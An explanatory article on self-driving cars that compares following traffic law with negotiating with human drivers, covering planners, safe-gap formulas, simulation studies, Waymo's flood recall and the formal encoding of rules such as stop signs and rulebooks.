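# Rule-following and negotiation in self-driving cars: are traffic laws easier for machines than human behaviour?

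## What is being claimed, and what driving consists of

Self-driving cars use software, cameras and other sensors to do some or all of the driving. Some still need a person to supervise, while others, mostly robotaxis (hired cars that drive themselves), carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. In February 2026 Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had 3,000 vehicles and was giving more than 400,000 rides a week, by the company's own count in *Advice, not control* (2026). These cars share the streets with people, who often break traffic rules. A common argument holds that moving the car is simple physics, that traffic laws suit a machine because they are already written down, and that the hard part is dealing with drivers who speed, roll through stop signs and settle right of way with a wave.

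### One van, three jobs

Suppose a two-lane street in Pittsburgh has a solid double yellow line down the middle. A delivery van has stopped in the right-hand lane, and its driver has taken a parcel into a building. A car coming up behind can pass only by crossing the line.

Part of the work here is physically controlling the car. It must slow in time, steer out and back along a smooth path, leave room in case a van door opens, and return to its own side before oncoming traffic arrives.

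Some of it is legal, and the law allows more than the road markings suggest. Under the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Rules of the Road in General* (1976), the chapter of the state vehicle code on everyday driving, no driver may go left of the line in a no-passing zone "at any time", except when an obstruction makes it necessary and the driver yields to any oncoming vehicle near enough to be a hazard. Britain has much the same exception. Rule 129, in the Highway Code's *Lines and lane markings on the road*, lets a driver cross a solid line "if necessary" to pass a stationary vehicle when the road is clear. Going round the van can therefore be lawful in both places, but it is hard to say when doing so is "necessary". Few people would call the pass necessary if the van driver is already walking back to the cab, most would after five minutes, and the statute does not specify a waiting time.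 Formal rules are the requirements in written law and in signs, signals and markings, and keeping them includes applying their exceptions.

The rest of driving is social. If an oncoming driver slows down and flashes the headlights, many drivers would take that as an invitation to go first. Britain's Highway Code permits a flash only to let others know you are there, but British drivers also use it to wave each other through, as Tennant, Neels and colleagues (2021) point out in *Code, Culture, and Concrete*. In Italy, a flash can stand in for the horn. An informal norm is a shared expectation like these, which road users hold without any law behind it and sometimes against the law. Negotiation is how road users settle who goes first through movement, position, gaze or gesture.

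Tennant and colleagues sort the rules of the road into four layers: physics limits what a driver can do, law fixes what a driver must do, official guidance covers what a driver should do, and social norms are what drivers tend to do. Combining law and guidance gives the three jobs above. Engineers have usually divided driving into strategic choices such as the route, tactical ones such as manoeuvres, and split-second operational responses. Stayton, Cefkin and Zhang (2017), in *Autonomous Individuals in Autonomous Vehicles*, trace that division to 1985 and object that it leaves out driving as a cultural practice, something people do in relation to one another. It has a more practical defect for the present question, because passing the van is a single tactical manoeuvre that draws on physics, law and social reading at once.

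The three jobs overlap too. Braking early is a way of controlling the car, and it is also a message to whoever is watching.

### The parts of a driving system, and who is driving

Driving software usually works in stages. Perception uses sensor data to identify what is in the scene, such as a stationary van, a double yellow line or an approaching car. Prediction estimates where each moving thing will be over the next few seconds. The planner chooses the car's path and speed, and control converts that choice into steering, throttle and braking. Engineers can write a planner as explicit rules and cost functions, or train a learned planner on recorded or simulated driving. In some newer systems, a single trained network does several of these stages together.

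The van is mostly a problem for the planner. In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, a book chapter from the mid-2010s, Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car meeting an obstacle in its lane on a two-lane road with a shoulder. Their planner assigned penalties to braking, going left and going right, then chose the option with the lowest penalty. When they made the lane boundaries absolute limits, the car stopped and stayed there, and together with the obstacle it blocked more of the road for the traffic behind. When they made crossing a boundary a penalty instead, the car went round on the left where the penalty was low and nothing was coming. The only change was how the programmers had represented the lane boundary.

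A decade on, the planning looks richer. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a paper on improving driving models and their training data together, gives the example of a parked service van that narrows the street without blocking it. The decision combines a sideways movement (shift left within the lane) with a choice about speed (keep passing while shifting), and comes with a short written rationale. The example also includes risks, such as an oncoming vehicle arriving midway, when the van would keep the car from moving back towards the kerb.

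The system includes remote assistants, people elsewhere who answer the car's questions or give it advice without driving it. Waymo had about 70 of them on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, too few to watch 3,000 cars, so the help must be occasional. By Waymo's account, they respond only when a car asks, and the car may reject what they suggest. How often cars get help is unknown. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies for its 2026 investigation, *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all seven declined to answer. Tesla disclosed that its remote staff can go beyond advice and drive a car at up to 10 mph. The safety engineer Philip Koopman doubts that the line between advising and driving holds even at Waymo. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a person who tells the car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. So when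 a robotaxi gets round a van, outsiders generally cannot tell whether the software managed it alone.

Who counts as the driver depends on the level of automation. The usual reference is SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines six levels, from 0 to 5. At levels 1 and 2, which are driver assistance, the system may steer and brake, but a human must supervise and remains the driver even if they negligently stop watching the road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) belongs here, despite its name. From level 3 up, what SAE calls an automated driving system does the whole driving task while it is engaged, though at level 3 it can still require a person to take over. Driverless robotaxis are level 4, which means they need no human driver but operate only within set limits of place and conditions.

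The distinction between supervised cars and robotaxis affects how to interpret the evidence. If a supervised car behaves well at a difficult junction, an alert human may be partly responsible, and if it behaves badly, that is weak evidence about a robotaxi with different software and sensors.

### Where the ranking comes from

The best-known statements of the argument are from 2017, when almost every self-driving car on the road was a test vehicle with a person aboard. In an Associated Press story that May, *What's holding back self-driving cars?*, Krisher (2017) described human drivers as the obstacle to the technology. He quoted Raj Rajkumar, who led autonomous-car research at Carnegie Mellon University and said that the cases in which human drivers rely on context were endless: "we know when to bend the rules and when to break the rules". Missy Cummings, then head of a Duke University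 laboratory on humans and autonomy, called driverless cars "very rule-based" and without social graces.

The story was persuasive mainly because of its list of local customs. The table shows these customs, along with the British headlight flash, beside the formal rules they depart from.

| Custom | What drivers do | Formal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with traffic | Exceed the limit by 10 to 15 mph | Posted speed limit |
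| California stop | Roll through a stop sign when nothing is crossing | Full stop |
| Pittsburgh left (also seen in Boston) | Let one oncoming car turn left as the light goes green | The turning driver yields to oncoming traffic |
| Ann Arbor queue | Cross a double yellow line at rush hour to line up for a freeway turn | Stay right of the line |
| Headlight flash | Invite another driver to go first | Flash only to make your presence known |

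Customs like these also exist outside the United States. In an earlier survey that Tennant and colleagues cite, 88% of 8,971 respondents in 15 countries agreed that "there are unwritten rules".

By 2017, Carnegie Mellon's self-driving cars handled the Pittsburgh left by waiting a second or more at a green light for the junction to clear. This crude rule let a car cope with the custom without understanding courtesy. It does not help when the self-driving car is turning left and an oncoming driver holds back to let it go.

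Barry Brown, who studies human-computer interaction at Stockholm University, made the fuller case the same year in the magazine *Computer*. "Driving isn't just a mechanical operation but also a complex social activity," Brown wrote, as quoted by Vice. Brown's evidence was 93 online videos. In one, a Tesla cut off a motorist who had made a polite gesture. In another, a human driver mistook the gap between two self-driving cars at a red light for an invitation to merge, when the software was only keeping its normal distance. In a third, a Google car at a four-way stop edged forward too little for the other driver to notice that it was about to go. *The Trouble with Autopilots* (2017), a conference paper by Brown and Eric Laurier, develops the underlying idea that drivers communicate through the movement of their cars and interpret the movement of other cars.

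Only nine of the 93 videos showed Google's self-driving cars. Most of the rest showed Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that was not designed to negotiate junctions. Clips that people choose to upload can show that a failure happens, but not how often.

Brown has continued this research, and people still hold the 2017 argument. A later study used 18 hours of footage from 70 videos, and the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023) describes a telling scene from it. A family of four stood at the kerb, and the adults waved an approaching driverless car on. It stopped beside them for 11 seconds, then set off just as they began to cross. They jumped back while the passenger shouted, "Sorry, self-driving car!" In an interview for Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown still said the main difficulty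 was timing, because cars take too long to decide and then start at the same moment as someone else.

By March 2026 Waymo had clearance to test autonomously in Pittsburgh, Rajkumar's own city, with a licensed specialist behind the wheel, according to Axios' *Waymo expands robotaxi push in Pittsburgh* (2026). By late July it was testing its newer vehicle there, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo — New Testing, Uber Fallout, Fine Bonanza* (2026).

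### Three questions that get confused

Rajkumar was talking about knowing when to break a rule, and Brown about reading other people. Someone who praises a robotaxi for sticking to the speed limit is talking about following a rule. The question in the title combines all three, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Testing whether self-driving cars break fewer rules than people do requires counting violations by both and dividing each count by exposure, the number of miles or occasions on which a violation could have happened. The roads should be similar and the method of spotting violations the same. Human violations are harder to count because nobody records every rolling stop. Crash rates are easier to get but measure something else, because most violations hurt nobody.

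*Does it cope when others break them?* The useful record here is of what happens when someone runs a red light or cuts in. It should include delay and blocked traffic as well as collisions, because a car that always gives way might never hit anyone and still be easy to bully. Krisher reported isolated cases of drivers pulling out in front of Teslas on purpose, knowing that the cars would brake. Brown warned that constant slowing could encourage other drivers to cut in, which raises the risk again.

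Counting cannot show whether a car knows when breaking a traffic law is right unless we first decide what "right" means. Researchers can ask people for their views. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) presents experts with an automated car that is taking a passenger to an important meeting and is behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The road has double yellow lines, no passing zone is in sight, and the opposite lane is empty. The interviewers ask what everyone will do and why. This is a good test case, but whether it poses a legal dilemma depends on the state. Since 2012, Pennsylvania has let drivers pass a cyclist in a no-passing zone if they leave four feet of clearance and have a clear view. *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, an interview from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, presents the stricter view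 that a car should break the law only to avoid a collision, but acknowledges that the industry does not fully agree.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. Gerdes and Thornton's car, which treated lane boundaries as absolute, broke no rule but blocked the street. Waymo has been moving the other way. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management there, told The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that cars that are too passive become disruptive. His example was similar to the van: a delivery truck stopped beside a double yellow line, where a driver should neither cross the line nor obstruct traffic. "Road rules can even conflict with each other," he said. Pennsylvania's legislature, at least, has already settled that conflict with its exception for obstructions. It has no such exception for the illegal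 U-turns that riders and bystanders were reporting at about the same time, according to WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025).

Not everyone agrees that traffic laws are easier for machines than human behaviour. Some engineers find the written rules hard too, because traffic law uses phrases such as "reasonable and prudent" that take judgement to apply. One computer scientist at a self-driving company told Tennant and colleagues that the law "is incomplete". Waymo says its cars are already safer than human drivers, and estimates that at least 841 people avoided injury over its 270 million driverless miles to June 2026. Others think people should adapt to the cars, including the same computer scientist, who expected the cars to "educate people" and wanted the law to follow the software.

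## Moving the car: how simple the physics is

Steering round a parked van is the part of the manoeuvre that engineers understand best. A planner can predict a car's path from its speed, the angle of its front wheels and its wheelbase, which is the distance between the axles. The usual tool is the kinematic bicycle model. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and it leaves out any sideways slip of the tyres. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) sets it out for a point midway along the rear axle:

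rate of change of x = v cos θ

rate of change of y = v sin θ

rate of change of θ = (v / L) tan φ

Here x and y are the car's position, θ is its heading, v its speed, φ the steering angle and L the wheelbase. The first two lines mean only that the car moves in the direction it is pointing. The third gives the rate at which it turns. Dividing the speed by that rate gives the radius of the circle the car follows, L / tan φ, which doesn't depend on speed. With a wheelbase of 2.8 m and the wheels turned 5 degrees, the radius is 32 m. At 10 m/s (22 mph) the car's heading changes by about 18 degrees a second, so it completes a right-angle turn in about five seconds.

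Stopping takes one line. If t is the reaction time and b the braking rate, then

stopping distance = v·t + v² / (2b)

At 20 m/s (45 mph), a car with a one-second reaction time and hard braking of 8 m/s² travels 20 m before it starts braking and another 25 m before it stops, 45 m in all. At twice the speed, the reaction distance doubles and the braking distance quadruples, for a total of 140 m.

Simple physics was enough for driving on an empty road two decades ago. In October 2005 Stanley, a Volkswagen that a Stanford University team had fitted with sensors and computers, won a US government race for driverless vehicles over 132 miles of desert. There were no junctions or pedestrians, and the team found it harder to locate the track than to steer along it. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set aside the task of following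 a planned path as "by and large well understood by control theory".

### Another car in front

Three people at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a model of driving in traffic. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: a car must not hit the car in front, must not cut in recklessly, must treat right of way as something others give it, must take care where it cannot see, and must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. The first rule requires a safe following distance, which has a short derivation.

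Suppose the front car, travelling at speed u, brakes as hard as it ever will, at a rate B. It stops after u² / (2B). The rear car, travelling at v, takes a time t to respond, and in the worst case it is speeding up at a rate a when the trouble starts. In that time it covers v·t + ½·a·t² and reaches a speed of v + a·t. Then it brakes at a rate b and covers (v + a·t)² / (2b) before it stops. The gap has to make up the difference:

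safe gap = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

If the answer is negative, the safe gap is zero. We only need to compare where the two cars stop, as long as the rear car brakes less sharply than the front one. After their speeds match, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

From this, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car will never run into the one in front if it starts from a safe gap and always follows one rule. When the gap becomes dangerous, meaning shorter than the safe distance, the rear car may accelerate no faster than a for the time t, and must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than B or rolls backwards. The planner can work through the surrounding cars one at a time and obey the strictest limit, so the calculation takes little computing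 power.

The trouble is in choosing a, b and B. Here is what the formula gives with both cars at 20 m/s.

| Assumptions | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| 1 s reaction, accelerating at 2 m/s² meanwhile; rear car brakes at 4 m/s², front car at 8 m/s² | 56.5 m |
| The same, but the front car never brakes harder than 4 m/s² | 31.5 m |
| The same as the first row, but the rear car reacts instantly | 25 m |
| 1 s reaction, no acceleration; both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 20 m |
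| The same as the first row, but the front car might stop dead | 81.5 m |

In the first row, the rear car travels 21 m while reacting and 60.5 m while braking. Subtracting the 25 m that the front car takes to stop leaves 56.5 m. In the fourth row, the two braking distances cancel, so only the distance travelled during the reaction time is left. The same physics gives both answers, but the first is nearly three times the second.

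Machines may react faster than people, which helps, but the third row shows that even a car that reacts instantly needs a 25 m gap if it must allow for a leader that brakes twice as hard. Two of the disputed numbers describe the rear car, so its makers can at least settle those by deciding what it will do. B depends on the front car, and they cannot know what brakes that car has or how hard its driver will press them, so an estimate of B is a prediction about behaviour.

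Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a very large B covers more of what might happen but makes the car extremely defensive, and they say regulators should fix reasonable values. They present the scheme as one reading of the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which a car that must never hit anyone from behind has to treat every car it follows as a race car, and would annoy the people around it. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates the Mobileye rules in formal logic, describes their line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts.

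The proof also covers fewer cases than it seems to. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019), a study paid for by Intel, which then owned Mobileye, confirmed the formula for ordinary cases but found that it can fail when the rear car has better brakes. Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s, the rear car reacts in one second and brakes at 8 m/s², and the front car brakes at only 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe gap of zero, because the rear car would come to rest first. But the rear car gets 2 m closer while it is reacting and another 2 m closer before its speed falls to match the front car's, so any initial gap under 4 m ends in a collision before either car stops. The paper adds a term to the formula to fix this.

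### What a 56-metre gap invites

On an open road, a long gap causes no problems. In dense traffic at 45 mph, 56 m looks to other drivers like a space in the lane, and the familiar two-second rule would leave only 40 m. If a car 4.5 m long moves into the middle of the gap, about 26 m remains in front of it and 26 m behind. The following car is now 30 m short of its safe distance and has to drop back. If it drives 2 m/s slower than the traffic, it takes 15 seconds to restore the 56 m gap, which another driver can then move into.

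The same disputed numbers determine whether the human driver who moved in did anything wrong. Under the settings in the table's first row, a 26 m gap is dangerous, so the driver cut in recklessly and is to blame. Under the settings that give 20 m, the driver made an ordinary lane change.

Longer gaps also affect everyone behind, because the lane carries fewer cars. If every car kept 20 m at this speed, one lane could carry about 2,900 cars an hour; at 56.5 m it could carry about 1,200. This arithmetic explains why a developer would want shorter gaps, and why the choice is not purely a matter for engineers. It doesn't show how often drivers actually cut in, which surely varies by city and hour.

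A car can also react sooner if it anticipates another driver's move. *Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios* (2024) modelled cars cutting in ahead of a car using adaptive cruise control, a form of driver assistance that keeps a set gap. Increasing the system's advance warning of the cut-in from zero to 0.6 seconds cut the average chance of a collision from 0.1 to 0.01. A sensing delay of 0.3 seconds mattered little when the other car merged gently but a great deal when it merged at a very different speed. These probabilities come from a model of risky merges and are not crash rates on real roads. On a real road, getting the earlier warning means guessing what another driver is about to do.

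### A planner that could see everything

*TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) came close to testing whether easy control and perfect perception are enough for good driving. Using a University of Michigan traffic simulator, also called TeraSim, the researchers tested a planner from Autoware Universe, a free, open-source driving system used in research. They gave the planner the true position of every surrounding object and the true state of every traffic light, so perception could not be at fault. Over about 6,000 runs it crashed 4.16 times per thousand miles, or once every 240 miles. Their figure for an average human driver is one crash in about 540,000 miles, a rate roughly 2,000 times lower.

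That ratio is startling and needs checking, because the simulator creates hazards on purpose. Its ordinary traffic imitates recorded driving, to which it adds what Sun and colleagues call adversities, such as a driver failing to yield, a cyclist swerving or a pedestrian running out against the light. Each has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. They say they calibrate the probabilities so that the overall accident rate matches real crash data. If so, the hazards are no more common than on real streets, and the planner handled them far worse than people do.

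But the simulator also has an accelerated mode, which makes dangerous events more frequent so that researchers can simulate fewer miles. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) explains the technique, called importance sampling, which tests situations likely to end in a crash more often. Researchers then have to correct the results. If the simulator makes a cut-in a thousand times more likely than it is in real life, a crash that follows should count as a thousandth of a crash. Sun and colleagues say their method remains statistically unbiased, which implies this correction, but they don't state whether they used the accelerated mode for the headline figure or, if they did, whether they corrected the count. They put the speed-up from this mode at between 1,000 and 100,000 times, so an uncorrected count could account for the whole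 2,000-fold difference.

Sun and colleagues don't report a control run with a simulated human driver in the planner's place, on the same streets with the same hazards. Such a run would have settled the question by showing whether the simulated driver's crash rate came out near the human one. They also don't break the crashes down by cause or fault, or say which crashes the human figure includes, which matters because a simulator records every bump while people leave many unreported.

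In an older objection, from 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that a simulator that is accurate for one way of driving may be wrong for another, because a new planner may do something odd that no recorded driver ever had to respond to. The one crash that Sun and colleagues describe in detail is of this kind, though it comes from a separate demonstration and not from the 6,000 runs. A car cut in sharply, the automated car braked to a complete stop, and once the road was clear it pulled away so slowly that the car behind ran into it. Sun and colleagues say that the driver behind was mainly at fault but that the cautious restart contributed. The simulation had to rely on an assumption about human behaviour, namely how soon a real driver would have noticed that restart.

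So the 2,000 figure isn't reliable, and it doesn't apply to Waymo, whose software is different. The crash described in detail is better evidence. The car responded to the cut-in and stopped in time, but its slow restart still helped cause a collision.

### Where the physics stops being simple

The braking figures so far all assume that the tyres can grip. The friction coefficient, μ, is the greatest force a tyre can exert on the road divided by the weight pressing it down. On a level road, a car cannot brake harder than μ times gravitational acceleration, a limit of about 8 m/s² on dry asphalt and about 1 m/s² on ice. On ice, the 45 m stop from 20 m/s becomes 220 m if nothing else changes.

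The steering model also fails at lower speeds on ice. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) puts the safe limit for the bicycle model at a sideways acceleration of half μ times gravity, based on a comparison with a much more detailed vehicle simulation. In the 32 m bend above, a car doing 10 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 3.1 m/s², which is within the dry-road limit of about 4. On ice the limit is 0.5, so the model holds only below about 4 m/s (9 mph), and a car taking the bend at 10 m/s would slide wide whatever its planner had predicted. Turning also uses grip that the car might need for braking, so a car in a tight bend takes longer to stop than the formula gives.

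An engineer can put all of this into better equations, but finding the value of μ for the next 50 m of road is much harder. Koopman and colleagues point out that two cars on the same road may have different grip, because the leader may brake on a cleared wheel track while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice. Tyres wear, brakes overheat or get wet in puddles, and a car does not automatically detect the change in its stopping power. If worn tyres cut braking from 8 to 5 m/s², the 45 m stop becomes 60 m. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car might test its brakes now and then.

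They also calculated how much the safe gap can vary. With both cars at 25 m/s (56 mph) and a half-second response, it ranges from 1.4 m, where the rear car has far better brakes, to 727 m, where the rear car is on ice and the front one has excellent grip. No one would put up with a car that always kept the longer distance. They propose dividing driving conditions into many small sets, such as dry, flat motorway or icy hill, proving a safe gap for each, and letting the car switch between them. The proof then holds only if the car has picked the right set, which it must infer from clues such as the temperature, recent rain or a bridge ahead.

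Hidden objects raise a similar problem. The stopped van might hide a spot 8 m ahead from which a child could step out. With a one-second reaction and braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop in that distance from 5.9 m/s (13 mph); with a half-second reaction, from 8 m/s (18 mph). The calculation is quick once someone has decided that a child might be there. But Koopman and colleagues write that if cars treated every parked vehicle as hiding a child, the result would be gridlock around the clock. People drive faster at midnight than when they have just seen a ball roll into the road, and a machine needs similar judgement before the formula is useful.

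Standing water has caused Waymo the most public trouble of these. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and carried on. The Washington Times (2026) placed the incident in San Antonio and reported that the flood swept the car away, with no injuries. The car was wrong to carry on, a mistake human drivers also make in floods. Its sensing and control had not failed in the ordinary sense, since it noticed the water and slowed smoothly.

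Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles running the software. The interim remedy used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely, but it did not make them better at judging water. Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it filed the report in May. On 18 November, during a storm in San Francisco, several of its robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams, as Campbell reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Waymo suspended the service that day.

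## Turning traffic law into instructions a machine can follow

The flooded road where Waymo lost a car had a 40 mph limit, which a computer can check by comparing two numbers. Texas also forbids driving faster than is "reasonable and prudent" in the circumstances, and no program can check that until someone has decided what speed is prudent for a given amount of water. Both are formal rules, but the speed limit suits machines much better.

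The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the difficulty in 1958 with an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a family car, but it's unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Studying the word "vehicle" more closely doesn't help, because the people who wrote the rule never considered those cases. Hart later used the term "open texture" for this feature of legal language, in which a term has a core of settled cases and a fringe where somebody has to decide. Lon Fuller, a Harvard law professor, replied in 1958 that even the core depends on what a rule is for. Suppose local patriots want to mount a working army truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but few people would apply the ban to it. Drivers face Fuller's problem when a traffic light is stuck on red, because the rule is clear but obeying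 it for an hour would be absurd.

Traffic law gives programmers less of this trouble than most law. The Dutch traffic regulations, for example, are short, rarely change and mostly describe concrete actions. They also settle many conflicts in advance. Traffic lights outrank priority signs, temporary signs outrank permanent ones, the lower of two conflicting speed limits applies, and a police officer's instruction outranks all of these. A program can apply that ordering directly. But the Dutch Road Traffic Act also bans any behaviour that endangers or impedes other traffic, so a car could obey every detailed rule and still break the law. This general ban overrides the detailed rules when following them would be dangerous.

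In 2015, police in Mountain View, California, stopped a Google test car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it. Google had capped its test cars at 25 mph for safety. The car was under the speed limit, but California also bans driving so slowly that it holds up normal traffic, unless safety requires it.

| Formal rule | What the car can measure | What somebody must decide first |
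|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Its own speed | Whether to allow any tolerance |
| Red light | Whether it crossed the line on red | Very little |
| Stop sign | Its speed and position | How slow, and for how long, counts as a stop |
| Giving way | Where others are and how fast they are moving | How small a gap would force someone to brake |
| Safe following distance | The gap ahead | How hard the car in front might brake |
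| Reasonable speed, due care, not impeding traffic | Its speed, the weather, who is nearby | What a careful driver would do here |

Even the rules for traffic lights are unclear when the light is amber. Dutch law requires drivers to stop unless they are too close for that to be reasonably possible. At 50 km/h, with a one-second reaction time, a car needs 26 m to stop if it brakes at 8 m/s² and 46 m at a gentler 3 m/s². Between those distances, whether the driver must stop depends on how hard it is reasonable to brake.

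### Writing down a stop sign

Researchers who turn traffic rules into code often use temporal logic, which extends "and", "or", "not" and "if" with words about time, mainly "always", "eventually" and "until". *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) gives "always stay below 50 km/h" and "eventually turn left" as examples. A program can check a planned path against such a formula before the car moves, or check a recorded path afterwards.

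Rule 171 of Britain's Highway Code covers junctions that have a stop sign and a solid white line across the road. The driver must stop behind the line, then wait for a safe gap in the traffic. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) paraphrases the rule as always stopping at the junction until there is a safe gap. A word-for-word transcription of that would be:

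always (stop sign → (stopped until safe gap))

The arrow means that if the left side is true, the right side must be too. The formula has two faults. The left side becomes true as soon as the sign comes into view, so the car would have to stop there, perhaps 80 m short of the junction. And "stopped until safe gap" is satisfied immediately if there is already a gap, so on an empty road the car could roll through without stopping (a "California stop").

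It works better to separate the stop from the gap:

always (arrives → (not over the line until stopped at the line))

always (enters the junction → safe gap)

"Arrives" must be true only at the instant the car reaches the approach to the junction. If it stayed true, the car would have to stop again every time it moved off and could never lawfully cross. "Until" must be the weak version, which doesn't require the awaited event to happen. Otherwise a car that turned into a driveway just before the line would count as breaking the rule.

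The logic is now in place, but its terms still need definitions. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) calls writing the logic codification and defining the terms concretisation. For a stop sign, concretisation starts with the line. Many American junctions have a stop sign but no line, in which case Pennsylvania's vehicle code requires drivers to stop at the near-side crosswalk or, if there is none, at the point nearest the crossing road from which they have a clear view of approaching traffic. The program also needs a maximum distance from the line, perhaps one or two metres, because a car that halts fourth in a queue is behind the line but has not stopped at it.

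The program also needs a speed below which the car counts as stopped. Sensor readings of a stationary car's speed jitter around zero, so a program that required exactly zero might never register a stop. With a threshold of 0.5 m/s, about 1 mph, the car could roll half a metre during a one-second "stop". Rule 171 doesn't give a duration for the stop, so the engineer has to choose that too. If the sensors give ten readings a second, the program can enforce a full second by requiring ten low readings in a row. Metric temporal logic, which attaches time limits to words such as "always", is designed for timed requirements like this.

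The safe gap is the hardest part to specify. Suppose a car must travel 12 m from a standstill to clear the crossing traffic, and accelerates at 2 m/s². This takes 3.5 seconds, during which traffic at 20 m/s covers 69 m. With a two-second margin, the car needs about 110 m of clear road. If a hedge hides everything beyond 40 m, the car's sensors can't establish whether the gap is safe. A program that treats an unknown gap as unsafe could wait there for ever, but treating it as safe would mean pulling out blind. Pennsylvania's code resolves this by requiring the driver, after stopping, to yield to any pedestrian in the crosswalk and edge forward to where the view is clear. The second formula therefore applies the gap to entering the junction, not to crossing the line.

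*Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) handles this kind of sequence by splitting Rules 170 and 171 into states, such as being at the junction and being on it, with conditions for moving from one to the next. None of these decisions is hard for an engineer, but the rule doesn't specify most of them, so two careful teams could choose differently and both say their car obeys stop signs.

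### What researchers have encoded so far

Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) surveyed this work in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* and found that most projects cover only part of a traffic code. Researchers have encoded German motorway rules, such as keeping a safe distance and passing only on the left. A team led by Maierhofer drew on both German law and the Vienna Convention, the international treaty behind many countries' traffic rules, and later added right of way and traffic lights at urban junctions. No project in the survey had encoded one country's whole traffic code and kept it up to date.

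The British work has concentrated on junctions. Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, wrote Rules 170 to 183 in Logical English, a restricted form of English that a computer can run as a logic program. They found that rules with a capitalised MUST, which restate legislation, translate fairly directly. The rest describe a good driver, in phrases such as "should" and "take extra care", and they expected these to need additional rules that supply common sense. They tested the system in a simulation of three roads and two junctions, and assumed that the sensor readings were correct.

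When a law is vague, developers have to get a specific number from another source. German law requires a "sufficient distance" from the car ahead. According to Manas and colleagues, Maierhofer's team consulted legal experts and court decisions, and used the German rule of thumb of half the speedometer reading in metres. At 72 km/h (20 m/s), that gives 36 m. The braking formula can give a much shorter or longer gap at that speed, depending on the assumptions. Another project studied hundreds of lane changes by human drivers to find how far a car usually moves sideways before it interferes with someone. A third project allowed a 5% tolerance on speed limits to match how the police enforce them.

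These are sensible ways to fill the gap, but they differ in authority. Court decisions are law, while the habits of drivers and police officers are informal norms, so an engineer who takes a threshold from human driving data is writing an informal norm into a formal rule.

### Ranking the rules

Sometimes a car cannot satisfy every rule at once. The best-known scheme for such cases is the rulebook, a ranked set of driving rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the version used at nuTonomy, a company that was developing self-driving taxis.

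In a rulebook, each rule is a function that scores a possible outcome, meaning the paths of the car and of everyone around it. Zero means full compliance, and a higher score means a worse violation. For a 45 km/h limit, the simplest function returns 0 if the car stays below the limit and 1 if it doesn't, but then slowing down doesn't improve the score of a car that has already gone over. Censi and colleagues suggest counting the seconds above the limit, or multiplying that time by the greatest excess speed. Ten seconds at 50 km/h is worse than five seconds at 65 km/h if only time counts (10 against 5), but better if the excess counts too (50 against 100).

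In minimum-violation planning, the planner generates candidate paths, scores how badly each one violates each rule, and picks the path that does best on the ranked list of rules. To compare two paths under a full ranking, it finds the most important rule on which their scores differ and chooses the path with the lower score on that rule.

Here is the delivery van from the start, with two candidate paths and a simple 0-or-1 score for each rule.

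| Rule | Wait behind the van | Go round it |
|---|---|---|
| Do not collide | 0 | 0 |
| Do not stay blocked | 1 | 0 |
| Do not cross the line | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the rules are ranked in the order of the table. The paths tie on collisions, and going round the van scores better on the next rule, so the car crosses the line. If the lower two rules swap places, waiting scores better on the rule that now comes second, so the car waits until the van leaves, even though the sensors, road and candidate paths are the same. If an oncoming car would make passing dangerous, going round scores worse on collisions, and the self-driving car waits under either ranking.

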